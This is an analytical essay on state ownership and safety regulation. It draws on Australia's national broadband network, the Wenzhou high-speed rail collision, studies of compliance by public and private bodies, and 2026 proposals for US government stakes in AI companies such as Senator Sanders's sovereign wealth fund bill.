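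The Coalition took office in September 2013 and soon had six reviews of the network under way, according to an Australian Senate committee report. In April 2014 ministers told NBN Co to cut costs and build faster by using a mix of technologies, connecting many homes through street cabinets and copper and others through existing pay-TV cables. The ministers also capped the state's equity at $29.5 billion.

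The review estimated that switching from full fibre to a mixed network would save $31.6 billion and at least three years. But the mixed network's estimated cost rose from $41 billion to $49 billion by 2015, which cut the saving by a quarter. The Coalition had campaigned against full fibre, so the Senate committee had good reason to examine who carried out the review and whether its data differed from the company's own.

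The change also reversed an important part of the company's purpose. Labor had created NBN Co partly to avoid depending on Telstra's copper network, and in 2011 Telstra had agreed to disconnect homes from the copper as the fibre arrived. In December 2014 NBN Co signed new agreements to take over the copper. A new government could just as abruptly direct a state-owned AI developer to do more safety testing, or less.

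Stopping would have been expensive, because a 2011 agreement required the state to cover NBN Co's costs if it cancelled the project or greatly reduced it. The original plan called for $13.4 billion from private lenders, who might have imposed some discipline. Instead, the government announced in November 2016 that it would lend the company the remaining $19.5 billion at about 3.7% interest, which meant the state had committed all of the $49 billion. This looks like Maskin's account of a soft budget constraint, in which finishing a disappointing project costs the owner less than abandoning it.

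### On time, with a different network

In December 2020 the communications minister declared the network built and fully operational. NBN Co had met the date in its first corporate plan, but only after the government let it use cheaper technology. The multitask problem would predict this outcome, because voters and ministers could easily check the date and the coverage, while the quality of a copper line is harder to judge from outside.

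The assessed value of the state's shares fell well below what it had paid for them:

| 30 June | Equity paid in | Assessed value | Value per dollar paid in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.2bn | $3.4bn | 65 cents |
| 2016 | $20.3bn | $13.1bn | 64 cents |
| 2019 | $29.5bn | $8.7bn | 29 cents |

By 2019 the difference was $20.8 billion, and the state had also paid about $4.1 billion in interest on the money it had borrowed to invest. Wagner warns that the assessed value reflects a single point in time. Accountants valued NBN Co by subtracting its debts from its assets, which often produces low figures during construction, and the value could rise once they based it on future revenue.

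Revenue has fallen short of forecasts, however. In 2010 the company forecast $5.8 billion for 2020–21 and $7.6 billion for 2024–25. Its telecoms revenue was $5.75 billion in 2025–26, according to NBN Co, so it roughly reached the 2020–21 forecast five years late. It had also expected to make a profit by 2020–21, but it still lost $963 million in 2024–25, according to ChannelNews' *NBN Reduces Losses to $963m Despite $1.19bn Government Top-Up*.

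NBN Co now earns an average of $52 a month in wholesale revenue from each home. This figure is not directly comparable with the $24 price planned in 2010, because many customers buy faster services. NBN Co's wholesale prices rise with inflation under an undertaking, a set of terms that a network owner proposes and the ACCC can accept or reject. The company therefore cannot freely raise prices to reach the original return.

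When the three demands conflicted, the government gave up the commercial return first and then full fibre. It kept universal coverage and uniform prices, which had the most obvious political support.

### Replacing the copper

NBN Co began returning to fibre in 2020 under the Coalition, and Labor expanded the program after winning the 2022 election. NBN Co says it aimed to make about 3.5 million premises with fibre to the node and 1.5 million with fibre to the kerb eligible for a full-fibre connection by the end of 2025. The Australian National Audit Office reports that the government provided another $2.4 billion in equity for 1.5 million of these premises.

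In January 2025 the government promised up to $3 billion more to upgrade the remaining copper connections, with NBN Co contributing over $800 million (Albanese, Gallagher and Rowland, in *Only Labor will finish the NBN and keep it in public hands*). The Australian Government now expects the programme to reach more than 99% of about 600,000 premises by December 2030. More than half of the premises are in regional areas. The combined budget is roughly $6,300 per premises. Ellie Sweeney, the chief executive, calls fibre for the last 1% "uneconomical", according to Region (2026).

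Building the network twice could make financial sense. Suppose that fibre to a home costs $1,000 today, while copper costs $400 today and must be replaced with fibre in 12 years for $1,100. If money can earn 7% a year elsewhere, the later $1,100 is worth $488 today, so waiting costs $888 in total. At 2.5%, about what the government paid to borrow in 2016, waiting costs $1,218, and the household has a slower connection in the meantime. The case for copper depended on high interest rates, or on doubt about whether people would ever need fibre.

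Scales criticised the ACCC for exceeding its authority when it warned the panel in 2009 that street cabinets were not a step towards full fibre. He also thought the panel should have tested the advice more thoroughly. He may have been right about the procedure, but NBN Co has since spent billions of dollars replacing the kind of network the ACCC warned against.

### Who will own it, and how the state pays its managers

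A 2011 law requires the state to keep NBN Co until the communications minister declares the network complete, the government's independent economic advisers report on a sale, a parliamentary committee examines their report, and the finance minister declares conditions suitable for a sale. Labor introduced a bill in 2024 to commit the state to public ownership. On 29 January 2026, Parliament received the government's reply to a committee report on the bill, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Government Response* (2026).

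Keeping the company would also leave the final cost to the state unknown, since the Parliamentary Budget Office points out that this will be settled only when a buyer puts a price on the network. Governments could keep describing their equity as an investment while critics kept citing the assessed value.

The state has more direct control over incentives. In its reply to the committee, the Australian Government (2025) says that the board sets the chief executive's pay within ranges fixed by an independent tribunal, and must link pay to performance indicators. A bonus for each premises connected, for instance, would favour speed over careful work. iTnews' *NBN Co's new expectations emphasise 'affordable' broadband* reports that a later set of instructions put affordability and transparency alongside the commercial goals, so the board has more goals to measure and balance.

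### Ownership, party politics and bad forecasts

Labor's best defence is that the market had not produced the network it wanted. None of the private bids offered value for money, and they left the state with the risk of compensating Telstra. Michelle Rowland, then Labor's communications minister, argued in The New Daily (2024) that public ownership would give people good connections wherever they lived, and that the Coalition wrecked a sound plan. The Coalition argues that the plan was flawed from the start. Fletcher (2014), then a Coalition MP, stressed that Labor had replaced a $4.7 billion policy with a $43 billion one in 11 weeks. The fibre rollout was also late by the time the Coalition took office.

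State ownership best explains how the project began. A private company would have had to show investors a business case before promising a $43 billion network, and it would have been very unlikely to choose to charge the same prices in Sydney and the outback. The government could promise the network without first making a business case because it controlled the money, and it could hide much of the cost because it expected a return.

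The change of government explains the switch to copper, but only part of the project's disappointing results. If Labor had won in 2013, it would still have had to find more money, raise prices or accept a later completion date. Forecasts were wrong under both parties. The estimate for full fibre rose by 65% in 16 months, though part of that rise may reflect the assumptions of reviewers working for a government that preferred copper. The estimate for the mixed network then rose by about 20% under the government that had chosen it.

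The $20.8 billion fall in value cannot be divided neatly among these causes. Any owner would have lost money while building a national network and waiting for customers, though a private owner might have lost less by leaving out the homes that were most expensive to connect.

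## Safety when the state is operator and regulator: the Wenzhou train collision and wider studies

NBN Co met its deadline by using old copper lines, which led to slower broadband and a second round of construction. On a high-speed railway, unfinished work can kill people. On 23 July 2011, one Chinese high-speed train ran into another near the eastern city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. The Ministry of Railways had built the network, ran the trains and wrote the safety rules, so no independent railway regulator could make it delay the use of new equipment. The crash is one of the clearest cases of a state body allowing safety-critical equipment into service too early, although the role of politics is harder to establish than the technical causes.

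### A green signal behind a stationary train

Railways usually detect trains by passing a weak electric current through the rails. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, and the signalling equipment marks that section of track as occupied. Good equipment also marks a section as occupied when something breaks, so that a fault causes delays rather than collisions. The LKD2-T1 equipment at Wenzhou South station lacked this protection. When a fuse in it failed during a lightning storm, it kept using data from before the fault, when the track was empty.

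In *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents*, Li, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the evening of the collision from the official report, government documents and interviews with railway experts. Severe lightning hit the area between 19:27 and 19:34. Train D3115 reached Yongjia, the station before Wenzhou South, at 19:51, and D301 arrived there at 20:12, both behind schedule.

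The dispatcher knew that some signals had failed, according to Railway Gazette. He let D3115 continue and told its driver to proceed by sight, at less than 20 km/h, if he reached a red light. The train's automatic protection system stopped it on the faulty stretch, and the driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again. The driver called the dispatcher six times and the station operator called the driver three times, but none of the calls connected.

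The faulty track circuit did not detect D3115, so the control centre's display showed a clear line and the dispatcher sent D301 after it. D3115 reappeared on the display only when it rolled onto the next section. Staff tried to radio D301's driver, but less than a minute later, at 20:30, D301 hit D3115 at 99 km/h. Four of D301's coaches fell off a viaduct, according to Beijing Review (2011). The two trains were carrying 1,630 people.

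Several people had made mistakes by then. A technician noticed three malfunctioning signals near Wenzhou but missed a fourth, which was wrongly showing green. Nobody warned D301's driver in time that another train was ahead of him. The dispatcher was working a 12-hour shift and handling at least ten trains, in a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute. The emergency rules put D3115's driver under both the dispatcher and the station operator, which made it easier for each to assume that the other was tracking the train.

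Li and colleagues count 112 causal factors, 64 of them individual errors and 48 failures of supervision or organisation, though the exact totals depend on how an analyst divides up the events. Many of the individual errors would have been harmless if the signalling equipment had shown red when it failed.

### How the equipment got onto the line

A subsidiary of China Railway Signal & Communication Corporation (CRSC), a central enterprise, designed the LKD2-T1. Han (2012) summarises the investigators' findings. The subsidiary never organised a formal development team, did not assess the system comprehensively and did not test it properly. CRSC, the main signalling contractor for the line, failed to supervise the work. The ministry failed in its duties during bidding and inspection, and allowed the equipment to be installed at Wenzhou South before it had been sufficiently tested.

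The equipment had been in use since September 2009, almost two years before the crash. That record was weak evidence of its safety, because the flaw became dangerous only when a particular part failed while a train was standing in the wrong place. A product can work well every day and still have a fault like this, which only deliberate testing would reveal.

The ministry had the authority to keep the LKD2-T1 off the line. It published the technical standards, set the safety requirements for new equipment and was supposed to check that suppliers met them. It also owned the Shanghai Railway Bureau, one of its 18 regional operators, which ran the trains on this line. If the ministry had rejected the equipment, it would have delayed its own railway and might have had to explain the delay to the country's leaders. An independent regulator would also have faced complaints about a delay, but it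 would not have been judging its own project.

Outsiders had little power to correct this. An Associated Press report quoted by Facts and Details described the ministry as "a government within a government" with its own police and courts. It was harder for passengers to sue the ministry in a court outside its influence than to sue an ordinary company, and no shareholder could ask why the signalling had not gone through its tests.

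Corruption may also have weakened the checks. The government had dismissed the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, on corruption charges five months before the crash, and other senior railway officials were under investigation for bribery, according to China Brief (2011). A bribed official might approve bad equipment even without a deadline to meet. But the findings Han describes about the LKD2-T1 concern missing tests and poor supervision, and don't show that anyone paid for its approval.

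### How far the timetable was to blame

Political ambition affected how fast the whole network was built. According to Yang and Cao's *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (2012), railways had lagged behind the economy since the 1978 reforms, and the government saw high-speed lines as a quick way to catch up. They report that the government admitted after the crash that it had expanded the network too quickly. High-speed rail was also a prestige project, with a status close to the space programme's, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011).

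The evidence about this line is weaker. It opened on 28 September 2009, three days before the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic, and Chinese officials like to finish large projects in time for such dates. But the timing does not prove that a minister chose the date or that engineers had asked for longer. The official report discusses whether rapid construction contributed to faults in the safety systems, which is far from showing that an order to open by a set date caused the crash.

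Haste is still a plausible reason for the missing tests, since skipping them saves months. But the supplier may also have wanted to save money, or may have been badly run, as it never set up a proper development team. If the deadline did have an effect, it was long before the crash, when the ministry approved the equipment.

Nothing suggests that politics influenced the decisions made on the evening of the collision. The dispatcher had two late trains and a display that showed a clear line, and a dispatcher at a private railway might well have sent D301 too. The storm, the fuse and the failed radio calls had nothing to do with a government target. High speed was not the immediate cause either. D301 had a false green signal and would have hit the stationary train even at a lower speed, though perhaps with fewer deaths.

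A private railway can also create dangerous time pressure, for commercial rather than political reasons. The Japanese government sold its last shares in JR West in 2004. In April 2005 one of the company's commuter trains took a curve too fast in Amagasaki and derailed, killing 107 people including the driver. He was running about 90 seconds late and had reason to fear the humiliating retraining that JR West gave to drivers who made mistakes.

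### Slower trains and less money

The government reacted quickly. The day after the crash, the new railway minister, Sheng Guangzu, apologised and ordered a two-month safety check, and the ministry sacked three officials at the Shanghai bureau, according to *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011). On 10 August the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to run high-speed trains more slowly. The ministry halted railway construction and recalled the flawed equipment. It also modified the controls on two other lines, one in Guangdong and one in Hainan, which suggests the danger was probably not limited to Wenzhou.

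Sheng had already announced part of the slowdown in April 2011, a cut in the top speed from 350 to 300 km/h, largely because of concern that corruption in construction had made the lines less safe. The state operator chose caution before an accident forced it to, but this followed a change of minister and did not lead anyone to find the flaw at Wenzhou South.

The ministry was also running out of money, after a soft budget constraint had let it build quickly for years. It planned to cut rail investment by 15% in 2012, to 400 billion yuan. Xin reports that its liabilities had reached 2.1 trillion yuan by the end of June 2011, up by nearly half in 18 months and equal to 59% of its assets. Yang and Cao write that the financing crisis slowed construction and that people doubted whether the ministry could pay its debts. Tighter credit may therefore have slowed the building programme as much as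 the crash did.

The State Council kept the plan for high-speed rail, which it still called "the right path". The five-year plan still included four north–south and four east–west lines. In September 2017, trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 km/h.

The investigation had its own conflict of interest, because the State Council both supervised the ministry and appointed the investigators. The investigators missed the legal deadline of 20 November for publishing their report, and the government gave little explanation. Unusually for China, state media criticised the delay. The report, published on 28 December, was tougher than many expected. It held 54 officials responsible, including Liu, so the state was able to punish its own officials, though only after the collision had killed 40 people.

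### Dividing up the ministry

Dong (2012), in an MIT thesis, analysed the crash as a failure of the whole organisation. The ministry and its subsidiaries had not analysed hazards systematically, their safety requirements were vague, and nobody really enforced them. They also seemed to have no clear policy for when safety conflicted with performance. Dong recommended a professional train safety authority at the highest level, with power over the rules for engineering and operations.

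In March 2013 the government abolished the Ministry of Railways. A new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains and most railway construction. A new National Railway Administration, under the Ministry of Transport, took over technical standards and safety supervision. The reform separated operation from regulation, much as Norway had done with oil four decades earlier.

The separation was less complete than it looked. Sheng, the last railway minister, became the first head of the company. The company ranked as a ministry, one level above its regulator. Rank matters a great deal in this system, so a regulator might hesitate to stop a project that a more senior official wants to open.

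The current rules give the regulator broad authority but leave much of the checking to the company. Under a 2020 transport ministry regulation, the National Railway Administration is responsible for supervising the safety of high-speed rail nationwide. Newer rules on railway acceptance, in force since 1 September 2026, require a new line to pass through these steps:

1. The builder and the operator organise static tests, tests with moving trains, and a preliminary acceptance. A panel of experts must take part if it is a high-speed line.
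2. The operator organises a safety assessment.
3. The line may open for initial operation once it passes the assessment.
4. Full operation may begin only after a formal acceptance.

The regulator supervises the process, but the organisation that wants to open the line runs most of the tests. Companies in other industries, such as aircraft makers, also commonly do much of their own testing. This arrangement works if the regulator has enough experts to find what the company missed and enough independence to stop a line from opening.

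China had no other high-speed collision on this scale in the following decade, while it built the world's largest high-speed network. The new regulator may have helped, as may the lower speeds, the replacement of faulty equipment and the adoption of European safety standards, which *Review of Practices of Safety Assurance in Chinese Railway* (2015) describes. Serious rail crashes are so rare that one decade's record is too little evidence to tell which change helped most.

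### Do public bodies break safety rules more often?

One crash cannot show whether publicly owned operators are generally worse at following rules than private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared thousands of public and private facilities subject to the same American environmental laws.

They expected public bodies to break the rules more often, for two reasons. A public utility that needs money for new equipment usually has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes, while a private one can pass the cost on to customers more easily. A public utility also has less to fear from the regulator. The residents the regulator is trying to protect end up paying any fine on a city's water department, and the regulator can hardly close the city's only water supply.

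Suppose a filter costs $1 million and the fine for not having it is $5 million. A private utility with a 30% chance of being fined can expect to lose $1.5 million by doing nothing, so it buys the filter. If a public utility's chance is only 20%, its expected fine is $1 million, the same as the price of the filter. The political trouble of raising water bills could then be enough to stop it from buying one.

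The first part of the study covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The second part covers 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About 89% of these were public. Konisky and Teodoro used regressions to estimate the effect of ownership, controlling for factors such as facility size, earlier violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

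| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital breaks clean-air rules in a given year | About 1 percentage point more likely (9% relative to the average) | Yes |
| Plant or hospital is a "high-priority violator" | About 1 percentage point more likely (20%) | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations per year | 0.02 more (14%) | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring violations per year | 0.18 more (29%) | Yes |
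| Violating plant or hospital receives any sanction | About 1% less likely | No |
| Violating plant or hospital receives a fine | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Violating water utility faces formal enforcement | About 3% less likely | No |

The differences in compliance are consistent but small in absolute terms. At these rates, a public water utility would commit one extra health violation every 50 years and one extra monitoring violation every five or six years. Monitoring violations include failing to take water samples often enough or to report problems quickly. They are the best measure of how well a utility is managed, because a utility that draws from a polluted river can break a health limit even if it is well managed. They are also the closest parallel in the study to an AI developer skipping its safety tests.

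The evidence on punishment is weaker, since only the lower rate of fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other results are still meaningful because their data include nearly every facility of these kinds. That coverage makes the figures a good description of what happened, but something other than ownership could still have caused the differences.

There are other reasons for caution. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the variety of facilities in the larger sample. In a 2008 study of American water systems, Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to compliance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its detailed results do include several differences, which broadly agree with their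 own findings. Public hospitals and utilities may also take on harder work that private ones avoid, which county statistics can only partly capture.

Even if public ownership causes more violations, selling the facilities might not be the best answer. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned that privatisation can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure. He suggested stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as alternatives.

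Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal, so the study mainly shows what happens when federal and state officials regulate cities. A national government that regulated its own AI developer would have a more direct conflict of interest. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal company that sells electricity, is a closer parallel. Its plan to build the Tellico Dam conflicted with the Endangered Species Act, and it lost a series of disputes with regulators and in court. Congress then passed an exemption, which allowed TVA to finish the dam. A private company can also lobby for an exemption, but a legislature is more likely to grant one for a project it regards as its own.

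In 1977 James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible". Konisky and Teodoro's results support the milder view that governments can regulate public bodies, but do so somewhat less strictly than they regulate private firms.

### Private companies with friends in government

Companies without a state owner can also get lenient treatment. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) found that the worker death rate at Chinese companies with political connections was two to three times as high as at those without. The pattern also held within companies over time, so permanent differences between companies, such as their industry, do not fully explain it.

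This study measures connections rather than ownership, and a state company could have more or fewer useful connections than a private one. But it supports the idea that closeness to officials weakens safety enforcement. If so, selling a state company would do little to protect its workers if the new owners were also close to the regulators. A private AI developer with close ties to a government could be similarly shielded from enforcement.

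Fisman and Wang also found that the gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to be promoted. This supports judging officials on safety, but their later work shows a serious weakness in such targets.

### When officials must stay below a number of deaths

In 2004 China began to set "death ceilings" for its provinces, which were annual limits on deaths from accidents. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. This made safety a separate criterion for promotion, which is the remedy that the multitask problem suggests.

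In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, published in 2017, Fisman and Wang compared each province's reported deaths with its ceiling. Many provinces reported totals just below their ceilings, and very few reported totals just above. Fisman and Wang considered it highly likely that officials had manipulated the figures, according to the American Economic Association, which published the paper.

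To see why the break is suspicious, suppose 60 provincial totals fall within 5% of their ceilings. Accidents depend partly on luck, so roughly half of these totals should be slightly above the ceiling and half slightly below. If 52 are below and only eight are above, either officials control accidents with implausible precision or they have adjusted some of the counts. They might move a December death into January or record it in a category that is still below its ceiling.

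Real efforts to prevent deaths could explain part of the pattern, since an official close to the ceiling in November has good reason to close dangerous mines and put more police on the roads. But even a determined governor cannot control the exact number of deaths, so effort alone would be unlikely to produce such a sharp break at the ceiling.

The ceilings may still have helped. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, and some of that decline may have been real. But the people with the most to lose from bad figures helped produce them, so the reported totals are not reliable evidence of how much safer mines and roads became.

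A state that put safety on an AI developer's scorecard would have the same difficulty. If it set a maximum number of serious incidents per year, managers could lower the reported number by fixing their models, by classifying incidents as minor, or by looking for them less often. Software incidents are easier to overlook than deaths, because a death leaves a missing person to account for. The state would need someone outside the company to count incidents, preferably someone whose promotion did not depend on a low total.

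### Safer state coal mines

China's coal industry offers the best-known evidence in favour of state ownership. In the early 2000s, official figures showed several times as many deaths per tonne of coal at small township and village mines as at large state mines. The true gap may have been wider, since the owner of a remote pit could hide a death more easily than a large company could.

State ownership is only one of the differences between these mines. The large ones had better ventilation, more machinery and trained engineers, and could afford to drain explosive gas before mining. Many small mines were operating illegally or expected to close soon, so their owners had little reason to buy equipment that would take years to pay off. A large private mine with the same machinery might have been just as safe.

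The usual measure, deaths per million tonnes, also makes mechanised mines look safer than they are. Suppose a large state mine and a group of small pits each have 1,000 miners, one of whom dies in a year. If the state mine produces a million tonnes and the pits, using simple tools, produce only 200,000, the pits have five deaths per million tonnes and the state mine has one, although every miner faces the same risk. Deaths per worker would compare owners more fairly, but the small pits in China were probably more dangerous by that measure too.

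State mines could also be very dangerous. An explosion at Sunjiawan, a large state mine in the northeast, killed 214 people in February 2005. American coal mines, nearly all private, had far lower death rates than Chinese state mines in those years. Much American coal came from surface mines, which are safer, but the comparison still suggests that technology and regulation mattered more than ownership.

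The Chinese government made coal mining safer by closing thousands of small mines and merging others into larger companies, many of them state-owned. Annual deaths in coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 400 in 2018, though stricter inspections and new machinery also contributed. State owners helped because they had money for safety equipment and could wait for the investment to pay off. The leading private AI developers are already large and have plenty of money and engineers, so state ownership would probably not give them the advantages that a large state mine had over a village pit.

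## Proposals for the US government to own AI companies

Most of the 2026 proposals for public ownership of AI companies aim to give ordinary people a share of the profits rather than to provide money or engineers, which the leading American developers do not need from a state owner. The proposals range from a gift of 5% of the shares to full nationalisation.

| Proposal | Who would appoint directors | Who could delay a release | Who would receive the money | Would the company still need outside investors? |
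|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% stake discussed by OpenAI | The existing owners, unless the deal gave the state a seat | Managers, or the government through powers it already has | The public, through a fund | Yes |
| Stakes floated by President Trump | Undecided | Undecided | The public, but officials disagree on how | Yes |
| Senator Sanders's 50% stake | A public commission, for at least some seats | The commission's directors, if they had enough votes | The public and private shareholders, half each | Yes, and raising money would cost more |
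| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | The treasury | No, but it would need money from Congress |

### Small stakes

OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, which would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion (Deutscher, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). The proposal is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. The talks were "very preliminary" in July, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress (Axios, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

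An ordinary 5% stake in OpenAI would not let the government choose any directors, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. When the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it also got no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government could ask for more control. When a Japanese company bought US Steel, the government obtained a golden share, which lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. Deutscher reports that it is unclear whether officials want something similar from AI developers. A golden share with a veto over model releases but no right to dividends would let the government delay a product without giving it a financial interest in the revenue.

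OpenAI would receive no cash for shares it gave away, so it would depend on investors as much as before. Even if the state paid full price for the 5%, OpenAI would receive less than half of what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised in its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026) reports that the listing raised about $93.5 billion.

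Voters would hardly notice the income either. A $42.6 billion stake is worth about $125 per person for roughly 340 million Americans. If it paid out 5% annually, each would receive about $6 a year.

In June 2026, President Donald Trump spoke of giving "pieces" of the companies to Americans and making the public a partner, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Industry supporters were thinking of stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump's officials differ on what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather put the shares in Trump Accounts, according to Munis's *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (2026). Trump Accounts are savings accounts for children, and the government deposits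 $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028.

The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July. The government seems to have reached no deal with either company by early December.

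Private donors have moved faster. In November Elon Musk and his company SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, promised two SpaceX shares to every active Trump Account (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). Bessent also said that one of Anthropic's founders planned a large donation. Such gifts can spread some of the gains from AI without giving the government any voting rights in the companies.

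The government's other investments show some problems with small stakes. It has put about $27 billion into some 30 companies, and the money is hard to trace, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). Several of the companies are private and file no public accounts. In the Intel deal, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier grant and to share in profits. If the government accepted shares from an AI developer instead of setting conditions on the developer's conduct, it could make more money but have less control over the company.

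### Half of every large AI company

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to have both money from large AI companies and control over them. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a bill he introduced on 18 June 2026, would make these companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, which would give a public fund half of each company. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train.

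A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate four of its seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four members could come from one party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the courts upheld that limit, members would be better protected from dismissal than Petrobras's chief executives are.

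Before the bill, Sanders's op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill instead requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which could be more than half. Suppose the fund holds 100 of a company's 200 votes, and the owners of 80 of the other 100 take part in the election. The fund then casts 56% of the votes. At most American companies, a shareholder with a majority of the votes cast can fill every seat. But if a few founders and investment firms owned the other half and all voted together, they could tie with the fund.

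The fund would also receive half of each class of shares. This matters at Anthropic, for instance, where an independent trust holds special shares that let it elect directors. A company that underpaid the tax would have to hand over enough shares to raise the fund's stake to 60%, which would give the fund outright control.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, safety is more likely to get attention if the owner rewards it separately, so naming it in the law is an advantage over a plain 5% stake. But the bill does not rank the goals or specify how to measure them, so a director could cite public safety to hold back a model or financial solvency to release it.

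The commission may also lack people who can tell whether a model is safe. A summary of the bill, also called *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes one of the seven seats as being for AI safety expertise. The bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a former head of sales at an AI company might qualify. Candidates could not have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and members could not join one for five years after leaving the commission. These rules would reduce conflicts of interest but put off many of the people who know the technology best. The bill also caps staff pay at a civil service rate of less than $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies pay their researchers.

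The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders presented it, according to Munis. Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership of shares but not a 50% stake. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Sanders will have to reintroduce the bill then, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Trump could still veto it, and he has never supported public stakes close to 50%.

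If the bill did pass, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. They could argue, for example, that a tax of half a company's shares is really a seizure of property, for which the government has to pay.

### Why the companies would still need investors

The Sanders bill would make a public fund a shareholder in AI companies without giving them public money. The fund would pay nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using it to rescue a failing AI company. In principle, that should keep the companies from counting on a bailout (a "soft budget constraint"), but they would then have to keep earning revenue or raising money.

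Raising money would also become more expensive. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 million after paying the tax, so the fund and the private shareholders each own $500 million of it. It then raises $100 million from new investors:

1. The company is now worth $1,100 million.
2. The fund must still own half, so its stake rises to $550 million.
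3. The new investors own shares worth the $100 million they paid.
4. The remaining $450 million belongs to the earlier private shareholders, who have lost $50 million.

Half of the money raised by selling shares would in effect pass from the earlier private shareholders to the fund, so those shareholders would prefer the company to borrow or to earn more from its products. Both could increase the pressure to release products, since lenders want regular payments and new products bring in revenue.

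The same rule applies to shares that companies give their staff, which are a large part of pay at AI companies. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose about half that value when the company paid the initial tax, and later grants would dilute the rest. Some employees would stay, but others could move abroad or join a start-up too small to owe the tax.

The bill would also give companies such as Google 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, and the parent could no longer own it. Google can currently fund AI development with advertising revenue, much as China Telecom can with phone revenue. A separate AI company would have to replace that money, which is one of the few sources of patient funding that private AI developers have.

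### A thousand dollars for everyone

Under the bill, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments and public services. The fund would start with about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The arithmetic is correct, because 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 for each of 340 million people.

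The companies would have to pay twice what the government receives in dividends, because private investors would own the other half of the shares and receive the same amount per share. The total of $700 billion a year is more than the roughly $630 billion that all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid in dividends in 2024. If the AI companies distributed half of their profit, they would need to earn $1.4 trillion a year.

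The table shows how the payment changes if the shares lose half their value, or if the companies pay dividends of 1.2% of their value, which is roughly normal for large American companies.

| Value of the fund | Dividends as a share of value | Fund's income | Payment per person | Total dividends the companies must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | 5% | $350bn | $1,029 | $700bn |
| $3.5 trillion | 5% | $175bn | $515 | $350bn |
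| $7 trillion | 1.2% | $84bn | $247 | $168bn |

Growing companies usually pay low dividends because they need the cash, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was profitable when Sanders introduced the bill. But half of each company would together be worth about $0.9 trillion at mid-2026 valuations, or 13% of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of large technology companies, some of which make good profits.

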